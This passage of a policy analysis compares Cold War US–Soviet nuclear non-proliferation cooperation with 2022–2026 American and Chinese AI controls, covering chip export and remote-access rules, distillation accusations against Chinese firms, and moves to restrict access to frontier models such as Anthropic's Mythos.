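The United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, but there is no well-documented case of the Soviet Union knowingly protecting an ally that was building a bomb. This may be partly because much less of the Soviet record is open. But the Soviets also had less temptation, since they kept close control over their Eastern European allies' nuclear fuel and had already learned from helping China what generous help could lead to.

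India comes closest. The Soviet Union had signed a friendship treaty with India in 1971 and did not publicly condemn its 1974 nuclear test. In 1985 Sergey Kislyak, a young Soviet diplomat, wrote in a book that Potter co-edited that his government supported full-scope safeguards. Three years later Moscow agreed to build two large power reactors in India, which had always refused such safeguards, with inspections only at the new plant. It also leased India a nuclear-powered submarine. The NPT allowed both, because the reactors would be under safeguards and the submarine carried no nuclear weapons. The terms were still generous for a country that had exploded a nuclear device, and India was a valuable partner against China.

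North Korea was a harder case for Moscow than most. In 1985 the Soviets used their influence over their ally as the treaty's supporters would have wished, persuading it to join by promising it power reactors. But North Korea did not allow full inspections for years, and meanwhile it was completing a reactor of its own that could produce plutonium.

### What the shared interest could withstand

Hostility between the superpowers did surprisingly little damage to their cooperation against proliferation. The Soviets continued the consultations while fighters armed by the United States through Pakistan were killing Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan. They also did not respond to Israel's bomb by giving one to an Arab state. Potter had warned in 1985 that Moscow might relax its own rules if American actions weakened the shared ones, and the Indian reactor deal perhaps did relax them somewhat, but neither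 superpower treated the other's exceptions as a reason to abandon the effort.

Their cooperation broke down when one of them valued a country's usefulness more than its nuclear restraint. Pakistan was useful against the Soviet Union itself, and American pressure on it nearly vanished for a decade. The United States exempted Israel partly because of the Cold War, but also because Israel had support in American politics and probably had the bomb already. South Africa was also useful to Washington in 1977, but not enough to outweigh the embarrassment that a nuclear test would have caused the United States across Africa.

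As far as is known, neither superpower gave a nuclear weapon to another country after 1968. To keep their promise not to do so, each only had to control its own weapons. Stopping a determined country from building its own usually required one of the superpowers to risk something it valued in its relations with that country, and by the 1980s Washington was unwilling to take that risk with Pakistan.

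## Why rivals restrained their own allies: explanations and conditions

The United States and the Soviet Union armed their allies heavily throughout the Cold War, but there is no evidence that either gave an ally a nuclear weapon after 1968. Scholars disagree about whether each government held back in exchange for the other doing the same, or had concluded for its own reasons that giving allies nuclear weapons was a bad idea. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the result, because a trade needs much more enforcement than restraint that both governments already favor.

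### Was American policy constant?

*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) argues that the United States has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons since the nuclear age began. Gavin calls this effort inhibition and ranks it as a third American grand strategy, beside containing communism and opening world markets. According to the abstract on the Rising Powers Initiative website, Washington applied it to "friend and foe alike" because it wanted freedom of action and protection from nuclear attack.

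This explains why the Americans worried about a West German bomb as well as a Chinese one, but it fits the 1950s badly. *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War*, by the historian Hal Brands, describes an Eisenhower administration that dealt with proliferation only occasionally and never formed a coherent strategy. As late as November 1964, Rusk was asking whether the United States should oppose proliferation at all.

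Gavin can answer that nuclear sharing was a way to keep allies from building their own bombs, and some supporters of the MLF saw it that way. But Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), wonders what would then fall outside the strategy of inhibition. If offering West Germany a place in a nuclear fleet and withdrawing the offer both count as inhibition, inhibition can't explain why Washington switched from one to the other.

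Pakistan raises a similar difficulty. According to Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, Washington never abandoned its aim there, because once it had failed to prevent a bomb it pressed Pakistan, like Israel and South Africa, not to test or announce one. That effort was real but much smaller than trying to prevent a bomb. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to the Pakistani programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". A standing American strategy can also explain only the American half of the cooperation.

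### Unruly allies or the German question

Some scholars see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else, and others as a grand bargain in which most states willingly gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both. A few states wanted the bomb whatever the others did, and only coercion could stop them. The superpowers could coerce a few holdouts but not dozens, so most states had to comply by choice.

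The superpowers also had to act together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other. If Washington cut off aid to a client over its nuclear programme, Moscow could offer that client a better deal. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and disadvantaged other states by it.

According to one explanation, the superpowers could have promoted a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each still expected to gain from letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Both changed their minds after France and China became nuclear powers and difficult allies.

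The timing supports only part of this. Khrushchev did turn against arming China because it was an unruly ally, but he did so in 1959, five years before China had a bomb. After the French test of 1960, the Americans offered their allies a larger share in nuclear weapons and kept some version of that offer open for about five years. The superpowers also began cooperating before they had learned the lesson. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) points out that they started supplying nuclear technology to allies in the 1950s and soon afterwards worked together to create the IAEA.

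Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian who reviewed Coe and Vaynman's article for the same forum, thinks that France and China had some influence but that Germany mattered more. In his account, the decisive change came when Soviet missiles became able to hit American cities. The United States had been able to share its nuclear weapons at little risk to itself, but now a war that began with a weapon in allied hands could destroy it. In 1960 a congressional committee had already found American control over some of the warheads in Europe dangerously weak. Washington and Moscow therefore wanted to settle matters in Europe, above all in Germany, which led to the treaty.

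Brands similarly sees the negotiations as a precursor to détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations. He concludes that the superpowers had much in common strategically in the 1960s, and that their cooperation strained alliances that both already had trouble managing.

Good evidence from the Soviet side supports the German explanation. In a document found by the historian Balazs Szalontai and quoted by Nuti, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty was directed against West Germany. He said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. Moscow's silence after India's test in 1974 is consistent with this, since West Germany had signed the treaty by then and a nuclear India might help balance China. The historian Marc Trachtenberg speculates that fear of a West German bomb also led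 Khrushchev to start the Berlin crises of 1958–1961.

Nuti writes of "strategic parity", which is too strong for 1966, when the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States. His argument needs only that each could do the other terrible damage. It also explains Soviet policy better than American policy. The two governments wanted the same text partly because they feared different countries. According to Brands, developments in India helped persuade Johnson to seek a compromise in the summer of 1966, and Kennedy had worried more about China than about Germany.

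### Competition among suppliers

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, looks instead at the kind of trade that helped India conduct its 1974 nuclear test. She argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on whether the great powers can stop suppliers from competing. When several countries are selling, a buyer can play them off against one another for a lower price, a better plant and looser conditions on its use. A cartel prevents this if its members refuse to sell the most dangerous plants and all demand the same safeguards on the rest. Gheorghe expects cartels to work best when there is one great power, less well with two and worst with several. She also expects them to work badly when the great powers are intense rivals.

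India is her best example. In 1955 the Americans were trying to arrange a research reactor near Bombay when Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviets might provide. Britain and France were also competing for Indian business, and that year Britain supplied a better reactor design than France had offered. Each superpower wanted the sale partly because it feared that the other would be more careless about weapons. India acquired American technology for separating plutonium, among other things, and first separated plutonium in 1964.

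Gheorghe's count of nuclear states is weaker evidence. Seven of the ten countries that built bombs by 2014 did so between 1945 and 1974, which she classes as years of intense rivalry, and only two did so between 1975 and 1990, when she considers the rivalry mild. But the seven include the two superpowers, and without them five countries built bombs in the first thirty years and two in the next sixteen, or one every six years compared with one every eight. The change in trade was clearer, as sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply once the Nuclear Suppliers Group began work, and the few that continued carried strict safeguards.

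Her periods also match the politics only loosely. The superpowers agreed on the treaty during the phase she calls intense, and they kept consulting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, during the phase she calls mild. India's nuclear test probably did more than better relations to make them organise the nuclear suppliers.

### A worked example

A few invented numbers can illustrate the difference between the trade and the shared dislike. Suppose each superpower has one ally that wants the bomb. A patron that arms its ally gains 2, because it has a stronger and more grateful partner, and the patron's rival loses 3. In the last column, the patron instead loses 1 by arming its ally.

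| What the two powers do | Patron's result if arming gains it 2 | Patron's result if arming costs it 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arms its ally | 0 | 0 |
| Only the patron arms its ally | 2 | −1 |
| Only the rival arms its ally | −3 | −3 |
| Both arm their allies | −1 | −4 |

In the middle column, if the rival holds back, the patron gets 2 by arming its ally and 0 by holding back too. If the rival arms its own ally, the patron gets −1 by doing the same and −3 by holding back. Arming is better in both cases, so both powers do it and each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not solve it, because each power would still do better by breaking the promise.

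Repetition can solve it. Suppose that the results recur every year, and that each power holds back until it sees the other arm an ally, after which it arms its own for good. The threat is believable, since a power whose rival has armed an ally prefers −1 to −3. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a power puts on a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff this year. A power that breaks the understanding gets 2 this year and −1 in every later year, which is worth

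2 − δ − δ² − δ³ − … = 2 − δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back has a payoff of 0, so restraint lasts if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, where δ is the weight a government gives next year's payoffs relative to this year's. This requires δ to be at least 2/3, so a government could discount the future by as much as a third each year and still hold back.

That result assumes that the rival notices the breach within a year. If it takes *k* years, the cheating government collects 2 each year until then, and the requirement becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/3. With a five-year delay, δ must be at least about 0.92, which means the government can discount the future by at most about 8 percent a year. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough to deter cheating.

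In the last column, −1 replaces 2 because a patron might lose by arming its ally, which could drag it into a war or stop following its lead. If the rival holds back, the patron now gets −1 by arming its ally and 0 by holding back. If the rival arms its own ally, the patron gets −4 by arming and −3 by holding back. Each power therefore holds back whatever the other does, without any bargain or threat.

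Neither government can be sure what the other will do, however, and an ally whose enemy has just acquired a bomb will press harder for its own. Suppose that refusing the ally would then lower the patron's payoff by a further 2, to −5. Giving in would yield −4, so the patron would give in. Each power would then hold back if it expected the other to hold back, and arm its ally if it expected the other to arm its own. The two powers need to reassure each other, which they can do with a public promise and some way of checking it, but neither has to compensate the other for its restraint.

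### Which cases fit

The Soviet Union stopped helping China build a bomb when it came to expect more harm than benefit from doing so. In 1957 Khrushchev gained Mao's support by promising him a bomb, but by 1959 he expected the alliance to draw him into a war. He ended the aid without any American promise in return, though he hoped to protect the test-ban talks. The United States helped Britain, which already had the bomb, keep its own nuclear force. It did not help West Germany acquire one, because it expected a West German force to harm American interests.

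The MLF came closer to the first structure. Some Americans expected it to strengthen the alliance, the Soviets expected a serious loss from it, and the two sides bargained over it. The example is too symmetrical for this case, because Moscow had no fleet of its own to give up and made other concessions instead.

Trade in reactors and fuel plants fits the first structure best. Each supplier gained from its own sales and was harmed by the others' sales, so they needed common rules, regular meetings and some knowledge of what the others were selling.

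The Israeli and Pakistani nuclear programmes help to show which structure governed the weapons themselves. If the Soviets had held back only because they feared American retaliation, they might have responded to Washington's tolerance of these programmes by giving a client a bomb. They did not, which suggests that they had their own reasons for refusing. This evidence is imperfect, because Washington only tolerated the two programmes and did not give anyone a weapon.

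### Five conditions

The explanations and the example point to five conditions under which two rivals are likely to keep a capability from others, including their own allies.

1. New holders harm both incumbents. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, starts from the point that the spread of nuclear weapons affects some states differently from others. Both superpowers feared a West German bomb, but an Indian one worried Moscow much less.
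2. Neither incumbent gains much by supplying or protecting a new holder. Washington still disliked the idea of a Pakistani bomb in the 1980s, but it needed Pakistan more than before.
3. The incumbents control the supply and have influence over their allies. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models how superpowers can combine threats and bribes to bring other states into such an arrangement. Neither works well on a country like India that can buy elsewhere.
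4. Each incumbent can see a breach soon enough to respond. A jointly crewed fleet would have been hard to hide, but a secret enrichment plant is not.
5. The deal leaves the rivalry between the incumbents roughly as it was. The treaty took no warheads from either superpower.

The conditions matter to different degrees. When an incumbent loses by arming its ally, the second condition is fully met and the fourth, detection, becomes less important. But even good detection may not be enough to restrain an incumbent that gains a great deal from arming its ally.

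### Is the list fitted to one success?

Comparing a successful treaty with failed attempts helps distinguish the conditions for its success from its other features. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, compares the agreement on NATO nuclear sharing that led to the treaty with two other American and Soviet efforts. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Moscow rejected it within two weeks. The other effort, a moratorium on nuclear tests, lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

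McDonnell concludes that such cooperation is more likely to last when neither side thinks the other will gain an advantage, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to conceal. The first finding resembles the fifth condition above, the second corresponds to the discount factor, and the third resembles the fourth condition. Open Skies plausibly failed because photographs would have revealed more about the secretive Soviet Union than about the United States. The moratorium suffered from doubts about whether anyone could verify a permanent ban. Neither effort aimed to keep weapons from a third party, so neither tests the first three conditions above.

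Earlier failures over third parties are more relevant. In 1946 the two governments could not agree to put nuclear trade under a United Nations monopoly. Gheorghe attributes this to their rivalry, but the fifth condition suggests a more specific reason. Only the United States had the bomb, and a ban would have left the Soviet Union without one while the Americans still knew how to build it. In 1957 they created the IAEA, but each was using reactors to court customers, so the second condition was not met, and the agency began with little authority. In 1963 and 1964 both feared a Chinese bomb, but joint action against it would have harmed Moscow far more than Washington.

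These cases all fit the list, but they are not independent tests of it, because it was written with their outcomes in view and so was likely to fit them. They still give good reason to expect trouble when a condition is missing, but an agreement may not follow even when all five are present.

The list also comes from a period with two great powers. Gheorghe expects cooperation to become harder with three or more, since any of them can block a rule or leave the others to enforce it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the non-proliferation system. Even in the 1970s, with only two superpowers, France could offer Pakistan a reprocessing plant that neither superpower wanted it to have.

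## 2022–2026: the controls the United States and China aim at each other

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the rivalry between its two sponsors roughly as it was. The main American controls on AI since 2022, by contrast, are meant to hold China back. China has restricted the export of some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms, since 2020, but its newer AI controls are still in draft, so most of the controls adopted since 2022 are American.

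### From chips to rented computing

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls, restricted the sale to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. According to Covington (2022), one part of the threshold for chips was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

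An October 2023 rule extended the ban to chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not specify whether a Chinese company could rent time on such chips instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China. Some of the chips probably also went on to China.

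In January 2025, at the end of its term, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries, and controlled the weights of certain models. It was the American measure closest to a non-proliferation policy, because it would have limited many countries that were not rivals of the United States. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and left its replacement largely unclear.

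The administration then loosened the ban on China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped its presumption against such sales and began to judge applications case by case for chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

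The bureau said the change was needed to maintain American technological superiority. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The sales earn American companies money and may keep Chinese customers buying American chips. They also give Chinese developers better hardware, so Washington was trading some of its lead for income and influence.

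On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, at roughly 16,000 TPP each.

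The control still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that already owns the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers above the threshold, and one already serving them has 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, like those that online shops and social media use, are exempt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer that rents the computing in its own name and trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

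Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates too, with an exemption for preapproved entities. The bureau threatens to impose import restrictions and stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, and export bans on the firms involved.

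According to the National Law Review article, the bureau says its 2023 rule had already banned renting to Chinese companies. This surprised lawyers. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, the bureau had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside export controls. It had also supported a bill in Congress to change the law. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes that credit as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

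The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Nobody had ever enforced that control, so the repeal changed little in practice. But it suggests that the administration cared more about how much computing power Chinese companies could use than about who else might obtain an American model.

### The distillation accusations

Chip controls do not stop a company from training on an American model's answers. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about the practice. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. In February Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had similarly complained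 that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies of distilling US AI companies' models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of the six companies' AI development. They also say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

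The agencies list the models they believe each company copied. They say, for instance, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also say that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, sent requests through resellers that hide the user's identity, and evaded geographic restrictions through proxies known as "transfer stations". When an American provider blocked one route, the companies switched automatically to another.

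Outsiders cannot easily check most of this, because the American developers and the agencies hold the account records. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after R1 had come out early that year. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3 and R1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have trained on its outputs without deceiving anyone.

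The agencies make a weaker claim about the Chinese government than about the companies. They write that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the government could have known about the campaigns without directing them.

Beijing rejected the whole account, which an embassy spokesman called a deliberate attack on China's AI development. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said China's progress reflected its self-reliance and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations". Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China also said distillation is common across the industry. That is true, and the American agencies themselves call the technique legitimate, but it does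 not answer the charge that companies disguised their identities and locations. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Anthropic has since reported attacks from seven Chinese laboratories, which supports the agencies' account, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and may well have been one of their sources.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. The agencies advised American developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers and never find out. The agencies' summary presents the harm as a threat to American technological leadership and does not argue that the copied abilities might spread from China to someone more dangerous.

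### Calls to slow down

A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of frontier AI. His essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

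President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported on 29 September. That day he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. China has not publicly offered to bind itself either. Mao Ning responded to the distillation charges by calling for more cooperation between the two countries, but she mentioned no limits in the remarks CNN quotes. Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping later in September led to a channel for AI incidents and an agreement to keep talking, but neither government announced limits on its own models.

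### How limiting each other differs from limiting others

China has not consented to the American chip controls, and the United States has not restrained its own developers in return, so the controls are not an arms-control agreement. They are neither a mutual limit nor a joint policy towards third parties.

| | One power denies the other | Both limit themselves | Both keep a capability from others |
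|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The rival, and the first power's exporters | Developers in both countries | Third parties, and exporters in both countries |
| What someone must check | Where chips go and who uses them | What each country trains | Sales, access and the release of weights |
| Where the checks take place | Largely in other countries | In the two powers' own data centres | In the supplying companies and the receiving countries |
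| Effect on the leaders' relative position | Meant to change it | Small if both comply, but large if one cheats | Usually small |

The losses differ in kind as well as in who bears them. An exporter that loses a customer in Brazil loses some income, while a developer that stops training a new model gives up what its government regards as a source of military and economic power, and has to trust that its foreign competitors have stopped too.

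Checking compliance would also be harder. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but from outside, a data centre training a frontier model looks much like one doing other heavy computing. Inspectors would have to enter the buildings that each government most wants to hide from the other and find out what the chips were computing. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors even to its peaceful nuclear plants. A limit on training would also miss progress that comes from better methods rather than more chips.

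Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, who are twelve months ahead of everyone else. If both countries stop for six months and the others do not, the American lead is still eight months, but the others are only six months behind China. The American lead shrinks to two months if only China secretly continues during the pause, and grows to fourteen if only the United States does. If neither country stops and both just withhold chips and weights from everyone else, the others catch up more slowly or fall further behind. The American lead stays at eight months if the policy hurts both countries about equally.

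### Where the two aims run together

A customer check in a Malaysian data centre could serve either aim. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those records might help show whether a Chinese company was renting the chips, or whether some other group was gathering enough computing power for a frontier model.

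The November rule on rented computing is meant to deny China computing power. Only customers from embargoed countries count towards its threshold, so a Malaysian or Brazilian company can rent more than 12 million TPP for its own use without triggering it. The separate licence requirement for five countries does affect local buyers, but the bureau justifies it by the risk that chips will go elsewhere. The controls still burden companies in friendly countries. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for chips that an American company may bring into Malaysia without one. Chip designers in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and, according to Holland & Knight, face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval.

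The list of embargoed countries, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, mixes the aims further. Washington and Beijing might both prefer to keep frontier AI from some of the other three, but Beijing could hardly help enforce a rule that puts its own companies in the same category.

Published weights reach the rival and every third party at once, so the aim of holding back the rival cannot be separated from the aim of limiting wider spread. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so if Moonshot did train it on Claude's answers, anyone can now download some of the capabilities that Anthropic had kept on its own servers. Measures against distillation may therefore slow the spread to third parties even if officials adopt them only to preserve a lead over China. H200 sales could speed that spread if Chinese developers use the chips to train models and then publish the weights.

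### Can the two governments negotiate them separately?

The nuclear record partly supports the view that they can. Washington and Moscow finished their treaty against new nuclear states four years before they agreed on any limits to their own missiles. They did so even though the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the negotiations, through a committee known as CoCom. In 2026 the distillation charges came shortly before a planned dialogue on AI safety and a visit by Xi, according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (News, 2026), and the visit went ahead.

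The contrary view is that denial makes cooperation on third parties impossible. The CoCom comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union already had its own uranium, bomb designs and warhead factories. Advanced chips are a main ingredient of frontier AI, and China still wants American ones, so the controls affect the same capability that the two countries would agree to withhold from others. Beijing could reasonably suspect that a joint limit on open models was another way to protect the American lead. Chinese companies would lose foreign users while still having trouble getting chips.

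The objection is persuasive about computing power, though "impossible" goes too far. If Chinese officials helped to check the customers of a Malaysian data centre, they would be helping to enforce the American rule against Chinese companies. China would have little reason to take part unless Washington offered it something on chips, or at least kept the results of joint checks out of American enforcement. Each government could more easily separate from the chip dispute a promise to make its own companies guard unpublished weights against thieves, because neither would have to supply chips to the other or admit the other's inspectors.

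## 2026: steps by Washington and Beijing to keep models from third parties

In the spring of 2026 an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gave both governments a reason to worry about who else might use frontier AI. It was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, errors that let an outsider break into a system. AsiaOne reported in May that the model had exposed major flaws and that banks and other companies were making urgent repairs.

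### Why Mythos alarmed both capitals

A tool that finds vulnerabilities can help a bank repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it can also help attackers find and use the flaw first. Even after a software company publishes a repair, customers who have not installed it remain exposed. Finding serious flaws used to require scarce experts, which limited what a small criminal group could attempt. With a model like Mythos, such a group would need fewer experts.

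American officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. The Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks on repairs and planned to do the same with smaller ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected Google and OpenAI to make similar advances, so guarding Mythos alone would not have helped for long.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, cites two people familiar with official discussions. They said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about what Mythos could do to vulnerable software, and feared that Washington itself might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said China needed its own Mythos.

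Keeping Mythos away from criminals would do nothing about that second worry, because the American government would still have it. But a criminal with Mythos could attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American one, so Beijing also had some reason to share Washington's fear.

### The Beijing summit in May

The two governments discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May, and CNBC broadcast an interview with Bessent about the talks on the 14th. AsiaOne reported, in its reporter's words rather than a quotation from Bessent, that the delegations were to agree on a "protocol for best practices" to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing the most powerful models. The report does not give a date for the protocol or list the models it would cover.

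Bessent's remarks suggest he was not thinking of a jointly written text. He called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China, and thought there would be no talks on AI if China were leading. He said Washington would put in "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world".

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce described such talks differently in October. It told reporters that China wanted dialogue with other countries based on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit, and wanted to deal jointly with the risks of AI spreading or escaping control (reprinted in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Both governments said they feared that AI would get into the wrong hands, but Bessent spoke as if the United States would write the rules, while the ministry expected to negotiate as an equal. By contrast, Foster and Roshchin drafted the NPT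 together in Geneva, and each could claim the text as his own government's.

### The American order of June

In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable (for the general public) and Mythos (for cybersecurity professionals). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The 22 June issue of *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen trade bulletin published by 深圳市商务发展促进中心, attributed the ban to the US Commerce Department.

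On 6 July the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心) reported that the department had revoked the order soon after issuing it. Fable returned after Anthropic added new safeguards, but two days later Reuters said Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations.

The order went further than the chip controls by shutting out even the citizens of allied countries. But according to Reuters, the administration's main security concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other "countries of concern" might misuse American AI. The order therefore looks like a measure against rivals that also affected third parties, though limiting access to a list of trusted users keeps out criminal groups too.

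It also showed how hard it is to sort users by nationality. A short list of approved organisations avoids this problem because someone has already checked each one, but it excludes nearly everyone who could have used the model harmlessly.

### Beijing's consultations in July

In the month or so before the Reuters report, China's Ministry of Commerce held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of Reuters' three sources said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones, and that any limits might apply only to future models. One said officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

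Some Chinese legal experts had already suggested how such limits might work. In May they discussed how to regulate open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed that developers file a simple notice for basic tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or remain unpublished.

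According to 聯合新聞網's *陸將嚴控AI技術出口 研議限制模型訓練關鍵數據轉移至海外*, the Financial Times reported later in July that Chinese officials were considering whether to stop foreign users from downloading the weights of Chinese models while still letting them use the models through the cloud. This would have ended the open-weight strategy that had made Chinese models popular abroad. Some companies told officials that the stricter proposals could slow Chinese AI development and make China less competitive.

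Chinese officials reportedly wanted to keep Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups. They had in mind Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that Meta had agreed to buy for $2 billion. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Officials also considered barring foreign manufacturers such as Qualcomm and TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. These reported aims had little to do with terrorists or small states.

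### The draft catalogue of October

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six of the AI technologies would be prohibited from export and 17 would be restricted, meaning that exporting them would require a licence.

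The table groups the AI entries by subject. It draws on that analysis and on *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Akin.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
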